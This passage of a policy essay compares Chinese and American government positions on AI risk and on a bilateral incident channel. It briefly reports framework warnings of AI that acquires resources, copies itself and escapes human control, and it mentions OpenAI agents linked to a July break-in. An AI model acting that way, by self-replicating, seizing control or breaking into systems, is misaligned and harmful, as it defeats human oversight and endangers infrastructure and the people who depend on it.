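Chinese regulators were earlier to base warnings on what AI might do. In a safety framework of September 2024, they wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to The Korea Times, they warn in the September 2026 version of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control. This warning is closer to a claim that others can check against measurements.

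In the same month, Chinese officials and state media rejected American calls for a slowdown. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman on "fearmongering" and a China Daily editorial that called the proposals by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. A government can take a danger seriously and still distrust a rival's proposed solution. But the editorial's complaint about motives does not show that the danger is small.

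American policy was no more consistent. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement cites evidence of how large the danger is or which guardrails would reduce it, so both rest mainly on how bad the outcome could be.

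An earlier agreement has a clearer basis in evidence. According to Axios, the two governments announced in September a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. OpenAI had taken more than a week to link its own agents to the July break-in. If agents from one country broke into a power grid in the other, officials could mistake an accident for an act of war. That risk is reason enough for a channel, even if AI has no chance of causing extinction.
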